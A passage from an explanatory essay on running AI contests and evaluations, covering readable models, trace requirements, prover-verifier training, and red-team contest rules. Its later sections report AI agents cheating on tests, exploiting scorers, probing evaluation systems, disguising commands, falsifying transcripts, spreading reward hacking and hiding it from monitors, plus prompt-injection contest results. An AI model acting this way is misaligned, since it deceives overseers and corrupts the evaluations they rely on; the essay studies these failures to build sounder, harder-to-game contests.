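Here *r*₁ to *r*₁₀ are the groups' risks, the α's are their weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. No weight can be negative, so a higher risk in one group never lowers the overall risk. An interactive page shows the whole calculation for any applicant.

Explanations written after the fact can be much less informative. Chen and colleagues give the example of a credit agency that praises a customer for using little credit and warns that having fewer than five accounts looks risky. Both messages are easy to read, but they leave the customer unsure whether to open another account.

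The team compared its model with others on data the models had not seen. It tested most of them twice, once with the original facts and once after splitting each fact into ranges, as its own model does.

| Model | Original facts | Facts split into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's readable model | – | 73.8% |
| XGBoost, a large collection of decision trees | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum | 69.9% | 73.1% |
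| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Random forest, another collection of trees | 67.9% | 69.7% |

The readable model lost no measurable accuracy. Its small lead over the next three means little, because results varied by about two points between test samples. Splitting the facts into ranges helped more than making the model complicated. The team ran this comparison itself, and the result may not apply to other kinds of data. Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that simple models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organized facts. But nobody has a comparably simple substitute for the language model inside a coding agent.

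Duke won a special recognition award, but first place went to a team from IBM, whose method was 71.1% accurate in Duke's test. According to FICO, the winner scored highest on how useful its explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but couldn't see the model's prediction, and on how long they took to read. This is a good test because it measures what a reader can do with an explanation instead of whether it seems clear. But a short, useful explanation can still misdescribe the model, so organizers who accept black boxes should also change a fact presented as decisive in the explanation and see whether the prediction changes.

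Readable models may not get built without a prize. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the Duke team's contest paper, acknowledges that businesses usually don't want to create such models.

### A complete trace as a condition for points

A contest at CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event, makes the trace a condition for earning points. Teams use language models to solve *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which they exploit a deliberate weakness in a program or code to find a secret string, the flag. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and results from 2023 to 2025.

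A solve counts only if the team submits a complete conversation log or an unaltered agent trace that leads to the flag. Reviewers check that the steps fit the tool outputs and the team's description of its method. In the main 2025 event, the challenge files included the correct flags so that teams could verify their answers, so a correct flag alone proved very little.

The organizers rejected eight submissions, two in 2024 and six in 2025. Most of one submission looked like a proper solution. Its script found the prime factor shared by two encryption keys, used it to break both keys and confirmed the result, but then printed a flag that somebody had typed into the code instead of decrypting the message. The judges couldn't tell where the flag had come from, so the submission earned nothing. In another case, a team entered its agent as autonomous, but a person had told it during the run which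 weaknesses to exploit.

The trace rule also seems to have affected what teams built. In a 2025 class for beginners, 14 of 18 teams added safeguards to their agents, such as blocking an agent from reading the flag directly or requiring evidence in the trace before it could finish. The instructors may have encouraged this, and there was no class without the rule for comparison.

Eligible entries received a score out of 100, and the organizers changed the weights every year:

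| Component | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 50 | – | – |
| Challenges solved | – | 50 | 30 |
| Creativity | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Speed | 10 | – | – |
| Demonstration or presentation | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Solving every challenge was worth 50 points in 2024 but 30 in 2025, with each challenge counted by its weight. The other 70 points in 2025 were for creativity and presentation, and a team could earn them all without solving anything. Autonomous or custom-built agents could also earn a bonus of up to 25% for detailed traces, even without a solve.

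These weights suit a contest meant for teaching, but they would be a poor way to find the most capable agent. They also give teams a reason to make their methods look original. Even so, 17 of the 18 beginner teams used the same basic design, a single agent in a loop.

The traces let the organizers compare how much work people and models did. In the main 2025 event, 17 teams that guided a model by hand solved 2.7 challenges on average, two teams with autonomous agents solved 5.5, and three teams that combined the approaches solved 7.7. Xi and colleagues warn that more experienced teams may have chosen more automation, and with groups this small, a few strong teams could explain the gap. They also stress that a complete trace doesn't mean the solution is good or that anyone learned from it. They plan to specify more exactly what a trace must contain.

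Teams recorded and submitted their own traces, which weakens the rule. Checking that the steps are consistent catches careless forgeries but may miss careful ones, and it could penalize an honest team that lost part of its log. Running entries in the organizers' own harness would address both problems.

### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Developers can also train models for readability. In 2024, OpenAI researchers tried this with *prover-verifier games*, in which a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) judges them.

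In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model only to get the right answers to grade-school math problems. Its accuracy rose, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on those of a less trained one, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

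The game repeats two steps:

1. **Train the verifier.** It learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. **Train the prover.** For each problem, it receives one of two roles at random. In the *helpful* role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the *sneaky* role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

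The sneaky solutions then become training examples for the next verifier, so the same trick is less likely to work again. In the version that worked best, a solution lost one point in either role if the verifier rated it below the average for its batch. If the verifier rated it above the average, the solution gained the difference between its rating and the average if it fit the role, and lost that amount if it didn't.

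One problem asks for the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. She is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the answer is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover got 36 by claiming that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The third-round arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to return to the question to notice that the 5 in 3 × 5 should be Aliya's age, 3.

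By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. It kept about half of the accuracy gain from training on correctness alone, and Kirchner and colleagues call the loss a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained on correctness alone in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

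The result is encouraging because nobody trained the prover on human judgments of clarity. But it comes from one set of easy problems with known answers, and a reviewer with an hour might not need solutions this clear. The method also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier was trained with roughly a thousandth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read.

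Kirchner and colleagues also tried basing the reward only on the verifier's approval, whether or not the answer was right. Small verifiers came to approve many wrong answers, and people got no better at judging the solutions over repeated rounds. The test with people was a pilot with design flaws, but the incentive problem is clear. A contest that awards points for persuasive explanations should award them only when the answer is correct.

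### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kim and Lee avoid most of the legibility tax by using two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
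| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |

The translator's final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, which is how the researchers measure its faithfulness. They also track the verifier's score and report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured during training, but they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They note that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its model could not reason before writing its proof.

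A translation of a solution can reach the same answer by entirely different reasoning. This is fine for a math problem, where the reader only needs a sound argument. But if an agent has moved money or deleted files, people need to know what it did, and a plausible but different account would mislead them. A contest can accept a rewritten explanation alongside the original trace, as long as entrants label it as rewritten and the organizers don't treat it as a record of what the agent did.

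### Scoring the record without scoring its tone

Penalizing visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to hide them. Organizers should therefore avoid awarding points for how careful, honest or innocent an agent's reasoning sounds. They can instead score whether the agent's report is complete and agrees with the actions the harness logged.

Suppose the harness logs ten important actions, such as changing a file or sending a message, and the agent's report mentions eight of them. Its completeness is 0.8. Reviewers then compare 20 statements in the report with the log and find that 18 are true, so its agreement is 0.9. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.72. A report with a single true statement about one action would have perfect agreement but a score of only 0.1. The organizers should decide in advance which types of action count as important, so that entrants can't leave awkward ones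 out of the count.

An agent that deletes a failing test and says so should get the same readability score as one that fixes the program and says so. If the readability score penalized the deletion, an agent could lose points for reporting it honestly. The rules on conduct can penalize the deletion separately, based on the log.

Even with separate scores, reporting a breach can cost an agent points if the organizers might not have noticed it. Suppose a breach loses *F* points, the organizers would find an unreported one with probability *d*, and reporting it adds *b* points for readability. Reporting pays on average when

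*b* > (1 − *d*) × *F*

With a 10-point penalty and a 60% chance of detection, the readability bonus must exceed 4 points. If the organizers' log raises the chance to 95%, a bonus of half a point is enough to break even. Organizers can also reduce the penalty when an agent reports its own breach.

Organizers can't confirm from the log why an agent acted. An agent may truthfully report that it changed a file but give a false reason for the change. To find out whether the stated reasons are informative, organizers have to test readers.

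### Human judges, model judges and tests of readers

Human judges can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as the flag typed into the CSAW script. But they are slow and expensive, and a rushed judge may reward neat formatting. Organizers should give every judge the same time limit and report it, because the 45-second results from the math experiment are weak evidence of how judges would perform in a careful review.

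**Model judges** can read every trace. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 48 conversations by how much the human contributed. It labeled 29 as dependent on the AI, meaning the AI led the problem-solving, and those conversations averaged fewer than two exchanges. Two people reviewed 15 of the 48 and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 12, or 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. The reviewers were also checking existing labels, which may have made them more likely to agree.

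Entrants can train against a model judge, as the sneaky prover did. In the prover-verifier experiments, attackers could fool a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fourth round of training. After the first round, they could not fool a verifier ten times that size within the training steps allowed. A larger judge is therefore harder to fool, but it may accept explanations that people can't follow. Organizers could use a strong model to look for errors and a weaker one to estimate readability, then have people check a random sample of both models' judgments.

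**Next-action tests** measure whether the reasoning helps a reader predict what the agent will do. The organizers stop a trace partway and ask the reader to pick the agent's next action from, for example, four options. A control group sees the same actions with the reasoning removed. If the control group is right 50% of the time and the readers who see the reasoning are right 70% of the time, the reasoning improves accuracy by 20 percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference that large takes about 93 independent predictions in each group.

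The test needs a control group because some agents are easy to predict without any explanation. If an agent keeps running the same test, readers might predict its actions correctly 95% of the time without its reasoning and 96% with it, so the agent gets credit for only one percentage point. The method can still undervalue a brilliant step that no reader would have expected. It also gives entrants a reason to have their agents announce each action just before taking it, so the organizers should remove such announcements or ask about actions several steps later.

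**Planted-error tests** measure whether readers can tell when a trace contains a mistake. The organizers insert a mistake into half of the traces and ask readers which ones are faulty. Each reader's score should be the share of faulty traces they catch minus the share of sound ones they wrongly reject, so that a reader who rejects everything scores zero. A reader who catches 40 of 50 faulty traces and rejects 10 of 50 sound ones scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

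The planted errors have to resemble real ones. In one version of the prover-verifier game, the researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the math. Human readers could use the same shortcut. Organizers can reduce this risk by changing one step in a real trace and revising the later steps to match, or by using mistakes that agents have actually made.

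I'd use the planted-error test for most contests where people will have to approve an agent's work, because it measures the job they will do. Sounding confident is unlikely to improve an entrant's score, since it makes errors harder to catch. The next-action test is more useful when a person has to supervise an agent while it runs. Both tests need many readers, so a large contest might use them only for the finalists.

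### Solving a problem without understanding it

A reader can pass both tests and still not understand why a method works. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, made a similar point about AI on September 11, 2026. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding.

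The medalists explain that the proxy used to work because a person's solution to a famous problem reliably contained new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas, often for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies can now announce solutions in quick succession, without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. The Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November also came without a conventional write-up.

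The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he replies that what counts as understanding has always changed. He argues that some human proofs are already thousands of pages long, too much for any one mathematician to absorb, and that a community can work through an AI's proof as it does those.

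Both sides have a professional stake in the question, and neither offers measurements. But they agree that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, and Nguyen assumes in reply that somebody will do the interpretation. A contest that rewards only solutions gives entrants no reason to do it.

Organizers who want understanding could hold back part of the prize until an entrant delivers an explanation, then test the explanation on graduate students. One group would get the explanation and another only the solution, and both would try to solve a related problem that the original result doesn't settle. If the first group does better, the explanation has taught them something they can use. The test takes weeks and requires suitable students, so it makes sense only for a few important results. The related problem also has to stay secret, or entrants will write explanations that contain its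 answer.

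## Protecting the scorer from the agents it tests

A chess program can only make moves, and a SAT solver normally just prints an answer. An AI agent can also use its tools to look for the answer key or interfere with the program that grades it, even if its developer never planned this.

The UK's AI Security Institute monitors its own security tests for cheating, which its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive. Every model the institute checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. On one task that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off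 a security alert.

### Weak points in a scorer

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews reported cases of cheating on benchmarks and identifies eight recurring kinds of flaw. The table lists a repair for each.

| Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|
| The agent and the scorer share a machine or a program | Score the work on a separate, clean machine |
| The agent can reach the answers, in a file or online | Remove them and restrict internet access |
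| The scorer runs text from the agent as code | Accept only data in a fixed format |
| A model judge obeys instructions hidden in an answer | Mark the answer off as data and test the judge on hostile answers |
| The scorer accepts loosely matching text | Require a structured answer with one correct form |
| Meeting an easier condition earns full credit | Score empty and deliberately wrong answers first |
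| The scorer believes reports that the agent can change | Have the scorer produce those results itself |
| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | Grant only what the task requires |

One flaw may be harmless until it combines with another. Open internet access, for example, gives nothing away if no useful answers are online.

### The Berkeley audits

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit these flaws in the scorers of eight well-known agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports their first results, from April. The agent solved no tasks, but it scored about 100% on six of the benchmarks, 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests work on a desktop computer.

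In May the group published BenchJack, a tool that directs an AI coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and build a working exploit. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks and reported 219 flaws. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the total is a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to cheat. A single benchmark-wide flaw was enough to cheat SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software repair tasks, because its scorer accepted test results that the submitted code could change.

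These results prove that the scorers could be fooled, but not that any published score came from an exploit. BenchJack was told to find exploits and studied the scoring code first, while a model in an ordinary test is told to do the task. But the exploits used only information and actions available to a model during a normal run, so a model could have found them.

Checking whether an agent cheated to get a published score requires traces, the records of what it did during the test. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the history of the code it was repairing. Excluding those answers lowers its score to about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

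The group also tried to repair the benchmarks. A coding agent patched each one, and BenchJack then attacked it again. The patches blocked nearly all of the original exploits, but the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of repairs, that share was below 10% on all four, and zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a test of web browsing. A different attacker might still succeed on those two, since zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. The benchmarks that stayed vulnerable had riskier designs that a patch can't fix, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process.

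### Do written prohibitions help?

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested how often models cheat when nobody has asked them to. They ran 22 models from seven companies on 23 capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench, a public security benchmark. The agents could search the web, where people had published solutions. Each model tried every task once under each of three conditions:

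- The prompt did not mention cheating.
- A plain prohibition told the agent not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test's own files.
- A stricter prompt listed the banned actions, warned that the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

| | No mention | Plain prohibition | Strict prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that involved cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
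| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 11 of 185 (5.9%) |
| Tasks passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Cases of cheating by web search | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Cases of probing the test's own systems | 15 | 29 | 20 |

(The middle column covers 21 models, because one model's run was invalid.)

All but one of the models cheated in the first condition. But nobody had told those agents that searching was off limits, so the 37.1% measures how much shortcuts inflated the scores, not how often agents broke a known rule. GPT-5.4, for example, passed ten tasks but cheated on eight of them.

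The strict prohibition cut cheated passes by 67 and raised clean passes by 42. Some agents apparently solved tasks whose answers they would otherwise have looked up. A score that simply removes cheated passes can therefore understate what a model can do.

A few models cheated more often after a prohibition, but this is weak evidence that the warnings backfired. The biggest rise was for Gemini 3 Flash, which attempted to cheat on seven tasks with no warning and 16 with the plain prohibition. Those sessions were unusually long, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The smaller rises are within the range of chance, since each model tried each task only once per condition.

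Prohibitions reduced web searches much more than they reduced agents' probing of the test's own systems. Seven models that had not probed in the first condition did so under the strict prohibition, though the numbers are too small to be sure that the prompt caused it. In seven cases under that prompt, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Organizers should state the rules in the prompt, because this is easy and helps, but they still need to block access to the answers.

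Organizers should also decide before the contest how to score the cheating they detect, because the choice can greatly change the result. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of these figures reliable.

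In a contest, counting a cheated task as a failure is the best default. If organizers leave such tasks out of the average, an entrant can raise its score by cheating on the tasks it would have failed.

### Agents that attacked an evaluation together

In July 2026 agents at OpenAI went much further and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Before the break-in, agents that were supposed to work alone left each other messages on an internal server for software packages, which they also used to reach the internet. Of the tasks they discussed in messages during the incident, 93% were among those 198.

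METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They could already generate the correct flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. Agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale. This figure is approximate because METR relied heavily on AI tools to read the material and says these tools are often unreliable.

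An audit can therefore give an agent a reason to tamper with its own record, so organizers should store the record where the agent can't change it. They should also avoid unsolvable tasks, since agents persisted longest and took the greatest risks on those. If organizers can't be sure every task has a solution, they can let agents report a task as broken and give credit when the report is right.

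### How cheating spreads

Agents can learn to cheat from each other without planning an attack. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so only a program that cheated could pass every test. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. The study included 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna.

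When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected by the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks where agents saw only their neighbors' code, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

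Rejecting cheats only partly deterred agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats but left them in the file, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the file showed that it had already been accepted.

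The wording of the rules also mattered. When lone agents read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Of the 68 team agents that had an empty file and did not read that sentence, 4 cheated. Organizers who explain how scoring works should add that passing a test by a forbidden method earns nothing.

These experiments randomized or otherwise controlled what agents saw, so they are strong evidence that exposure causes cheating in this setting. They are weaker evidence about how often it would happen elsewhere, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and honest agents could never pass all the tests. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

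In contests with teams of agents, the safest course is to accept work only after it passes hidden tests and to keep cheats out of any shared file. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat stops the spread, but agents can't copy code they never see. Starting each task in a new conversation also helps. On a second problem with an empty file, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

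### Grading errors that changed rankings

A scorer can also rank agents wrongly when no one cheats. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) checked the published records of two respected leaderboards, HAL and τ²-bench, and found four kinds of error.

The most consequential scoring error affected a HAL test in which agents change flight bookings for a simulated customer. The scorer ran only when a conversation formally ended, and HAL stored ungraded conversations as failures. HAL had run nine models with both a general-purpose agent and an agent designed for this test. The general-purpose agent often sent a last message and stopped without triggering the formal ending, so the scorer graded only 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the other agent. With those failures counted, the general-purpose agent trailed by 13 percentage points on tasks that involved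 the booking database.

When Liu graded the missing conversations, the general agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the overall gap disappeared. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because they only require the database to stay unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the rate rose only from 28% to 33%. The general agent still trailed with seven of the nine models, so the corrected scores don't show that it is the better agent. But the correction reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings among the 27 separate runs of the two agents.

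HAL's cost figures counted some model calls twice. One run that cost $74.99 was listed at $149.98, but other runs were listed correctly, so readers could not correct the list by halving every figure. The archived traces were also unreliable. To check an answer, the scorer carried out the correct steps itself, and the software saved them as if the agent had taken them. This happened in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had not used any tools, yet the record showed the complete solution.

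The problems at τ²-bench arose when its developers changed the scoring software. One announced correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In another case, the command for regrading old results misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points, but still printed a score for each without any warning.

These scores all looked plausible, so nobody could have found the errors from them alone. HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors on their site within five weeks and added notes, but as of November 3 they had not replaced the old figures.

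### What to check and when

Organizers should run the scorer on a machine that the agent can't reach and have someone who didn't build the set-up attack it. In Nguyen's local version of the Gemma coding contest, the first container for running agents passed all 52 of its scripted escape tests, but reviewers found four serious weaknesses. Across all versions of the container, nine serious weaknesses came from things it shared with its host, such as files, disk space and the model server.

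**Organizers should run null and cheating entrants first.** A do-nothing baseline should fail and a known correct solution should pass. Nguyen confirmed both for each of 481 repair tasks. Organizers should also try an agent that lists every possible answer. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, gave credit both for such lists and for doing nothing. A tool like BenchJack can then search for less obvious exploits.

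Organizers should keep complete traces and record whether each entry came from the agent, the simulated user or the scorer. They should also publish the share of attempts that the scorer graded. A label of "30% correct, 51% graded" would have revealed HAL's problem immediately.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AI reviewers because it had too many transcripts to read by hand, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. AI reviewers can miss cheating. In the Cybench study, the model judge overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so Kouremetis and colleagues added an automatic search for suspicious commands and had a person settle the remaining disagreements. People should also read a sample of the transcripts that no tool has flagged, to estimate how much the tools miss.

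Asking an agent whether it cheated cannot replace an audit. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

Human reviewers also disagree. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), two people assessed the evidence about possible contamination of HAL's tests and initially disagreed on 27 of 117 judgments. Two reviewers should therefore examine any case that could lead to a penalty.

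When organizers correct scores, they should publish the scores from before and after the correction and name the scorer version behind each. They should also include the correction in the downloadable data, because people who use the data may never see a note on the website. Auditors need to do the same for their own mistakes. Liu's first report missed 73 conversations that the scorer had graded, and Liu later published a correction.

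### How large a penalty has to be

Audits deter cheating only if the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a successful cheat adds *G* points. The organizers audit it with probability *p*, and an audit detects it with probability *d*. If they catch the entrant, they remove the *G* points and deduct a further *L*. The entrant keeps the gain with probability 1 − *pd* and pays the penalty with probability *pd*, so cheating loses points on average when

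*pd* × *L* > (1 − *pd*) × *G*

Adding *pd* × *G* to both sides gives the simpler condition

*p* × *d* × (*G* + *L*) > *G*

With *p* = 0.1, *d* = 0.8 and *G* = 10, this becomes 0.08 × (10 + *L*) > 10, so *L* must exceed 115. In a contest worth 100 points, even disqualification would not be enough, because no entrant has 115 honest points to lose. More frequent audits reduce the necessary penalty quickly:

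| Chance of an audit | Penalty needed for a 10-point cheat, if audits detect 80% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 115 |
| 25% | 40 |
| 50% | 15 |
| 100% | 2.5 |

Organizers can therefore deter a lot of cheating by auditing every entry that is about to win a prize. For the other entries, reading a few traces from each works better than reading all the traces from a few. Suppose an entrant cheats on ten tasks worth one point each. If the organizers read a random 10% of its traces and detect 80% of the cheats they read, they catch the entrant with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. A penalty of 8 points on top of the lost gain is then enough to deter it. If they read every trace from a random tenth of the entries, they catch this entrant only about 10% of the time and need a penalty of more than 90 points.

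Rewarding honesty also lowers the penalty needed to deter cheating. If correctly reporting a broken task earns 4 points, a cheat worth 10 points gains only 6 more than the honest choice. In the original example, the necessary penalty falls from 115 to 65 points.

The formula assumes that the entrant weighs the odds. Developers can do that, but losing points after a contest doesn't change a model's weights. The model will behave the same way next time unless its developer subtracts the penalty from its reward in training or discards versions that cheat. The Cybench study found that a threat in the prompt can also change what a model does, but this effect depends on the text, not on whether anyone will carry out the threat.

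Without such a penalty, training can make cheating more common. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded agents for probing their test environment, and that this behavior increased during the run.

Penalties in training bring a different risk: they can teach a model to hide its cheating, because it loses reward only for the cheating that gets detected. Vaid cites an experiment in which agents trained against a monitor of their written reasoning kept cheating but stopped revealing their intent. If training lowers the detection rate from 80% to 20%, the penalty needed to offset a 10-point cheat rises from 2.5 to 40, even with an audit of every run. METR warns that a future model that shows less misconduct may have learned to evade detection. Developers should therefore keep at least one method of detection out of training and use it only to check the finished model.

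## Setting the rules of a red-team contest

In a *red-team contest*, organizers pay people or programs to make a system fail. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes these contests as valuable because real attackers keep adapting to their targets, which a fixed set of test attacks can't do.

Paying for failures creates problems that other contests don't have. An AI model can fail in thousands of nearly identical ways, so the organizers may pay for the same discovery repeatedly. The entries could also help criminals. If entrants find few failures, the system may be safe, or the entrants may not have tried very hard.

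### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan held what was then the largest public red-teaming contest for AI agents. Its sponsors included AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Entrants attacked 22 language models working as agents with simulated tools, trying to cause 44 specific behaviors, such as revealing private data or making a forbidden transaction. Gray Swan released new behaviors in four waves, about a week apart.

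Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* gave the models false names, and entrants could be disqualified for trying to identify them. An AI judge ruled on each attack immediately, and entrants could appeal to human experts. Entrants had to write every attack by hand and keep it private until 30 days after the contest.

The rules call a successful attack a *break*, and each entrant could count only one break per model and behavior. The prizes came to $171,800:

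| Prize | Total | How to win |
|---|---|---|
| Most breaks | $86,000 | Rank high in one of the first three waves or overall, with speed breaking ties |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Receive an equal share for each break |
| First breaks | $25,800 | Be first to cause all of a wave's behaviors in one model |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | Report the most harmless requests that agents refuse |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | Be among the first 50 new entrants to score a break |

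*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break the models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Entrants broke every model on every behavior, but some models were much harder to break. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.47 breaks per 100 chats for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning and 6.49 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The rules rewarded breadth by paying nothing for repeated breaks, which gave people who had finished with the easy models a reason to try the hard ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning drew 118,905 chats, compared with 76,228 for Llama 3.3 70B. The top five entrants each had 924 breaks, which equals 44 behaviors times 21 models and suggests that they had run out of targets. Speed decided their order, but first place overall paid only $2,000. The fourth-placed entrant earned the most in total, $9,262.

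The count of breaks is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses the entrants found. With 22 models and 44 behaviors, there were at most 968 combinations, so the average combination was broken about 64 times. The prizes also didn't depend on severity or novelty, so a trivial leak counted as much as a dangerous action. And because the rules banned automated tools, the results don't show how the models would withstand attack software.

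Success rates also depend on whether organizers divide by attempts or by user sessions. The 62,000 breaks amount to 3.4% of attempts, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an overall rate of 12.7% because it measures success per session. By that measure, attacks hidden in data the agent reads succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

Gray Swan focused on hidden attacks in a later three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and an AI model judged the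 message.

The organizers also gave each entrant a different set of false model names, listed alphabetically, with the first one selected by default. This made the default model effectively random, so no model attracted extra attacks just because it came first. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest has since returned several times.

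### How instructions affect the results

Two contests with the same prizes can still produce different findings if they give entrants different instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 red-team exercises with human attackers and 190 automated methods. They found wide variation:

- **Time.** Human exercises lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks.
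- **Length.** One exercise limited messages to 30 words. Another gave no points for attacks that took more than a set number of turns.
- **Pay.** It ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work. Some organizers also appealed to people's wish to make AI safer.
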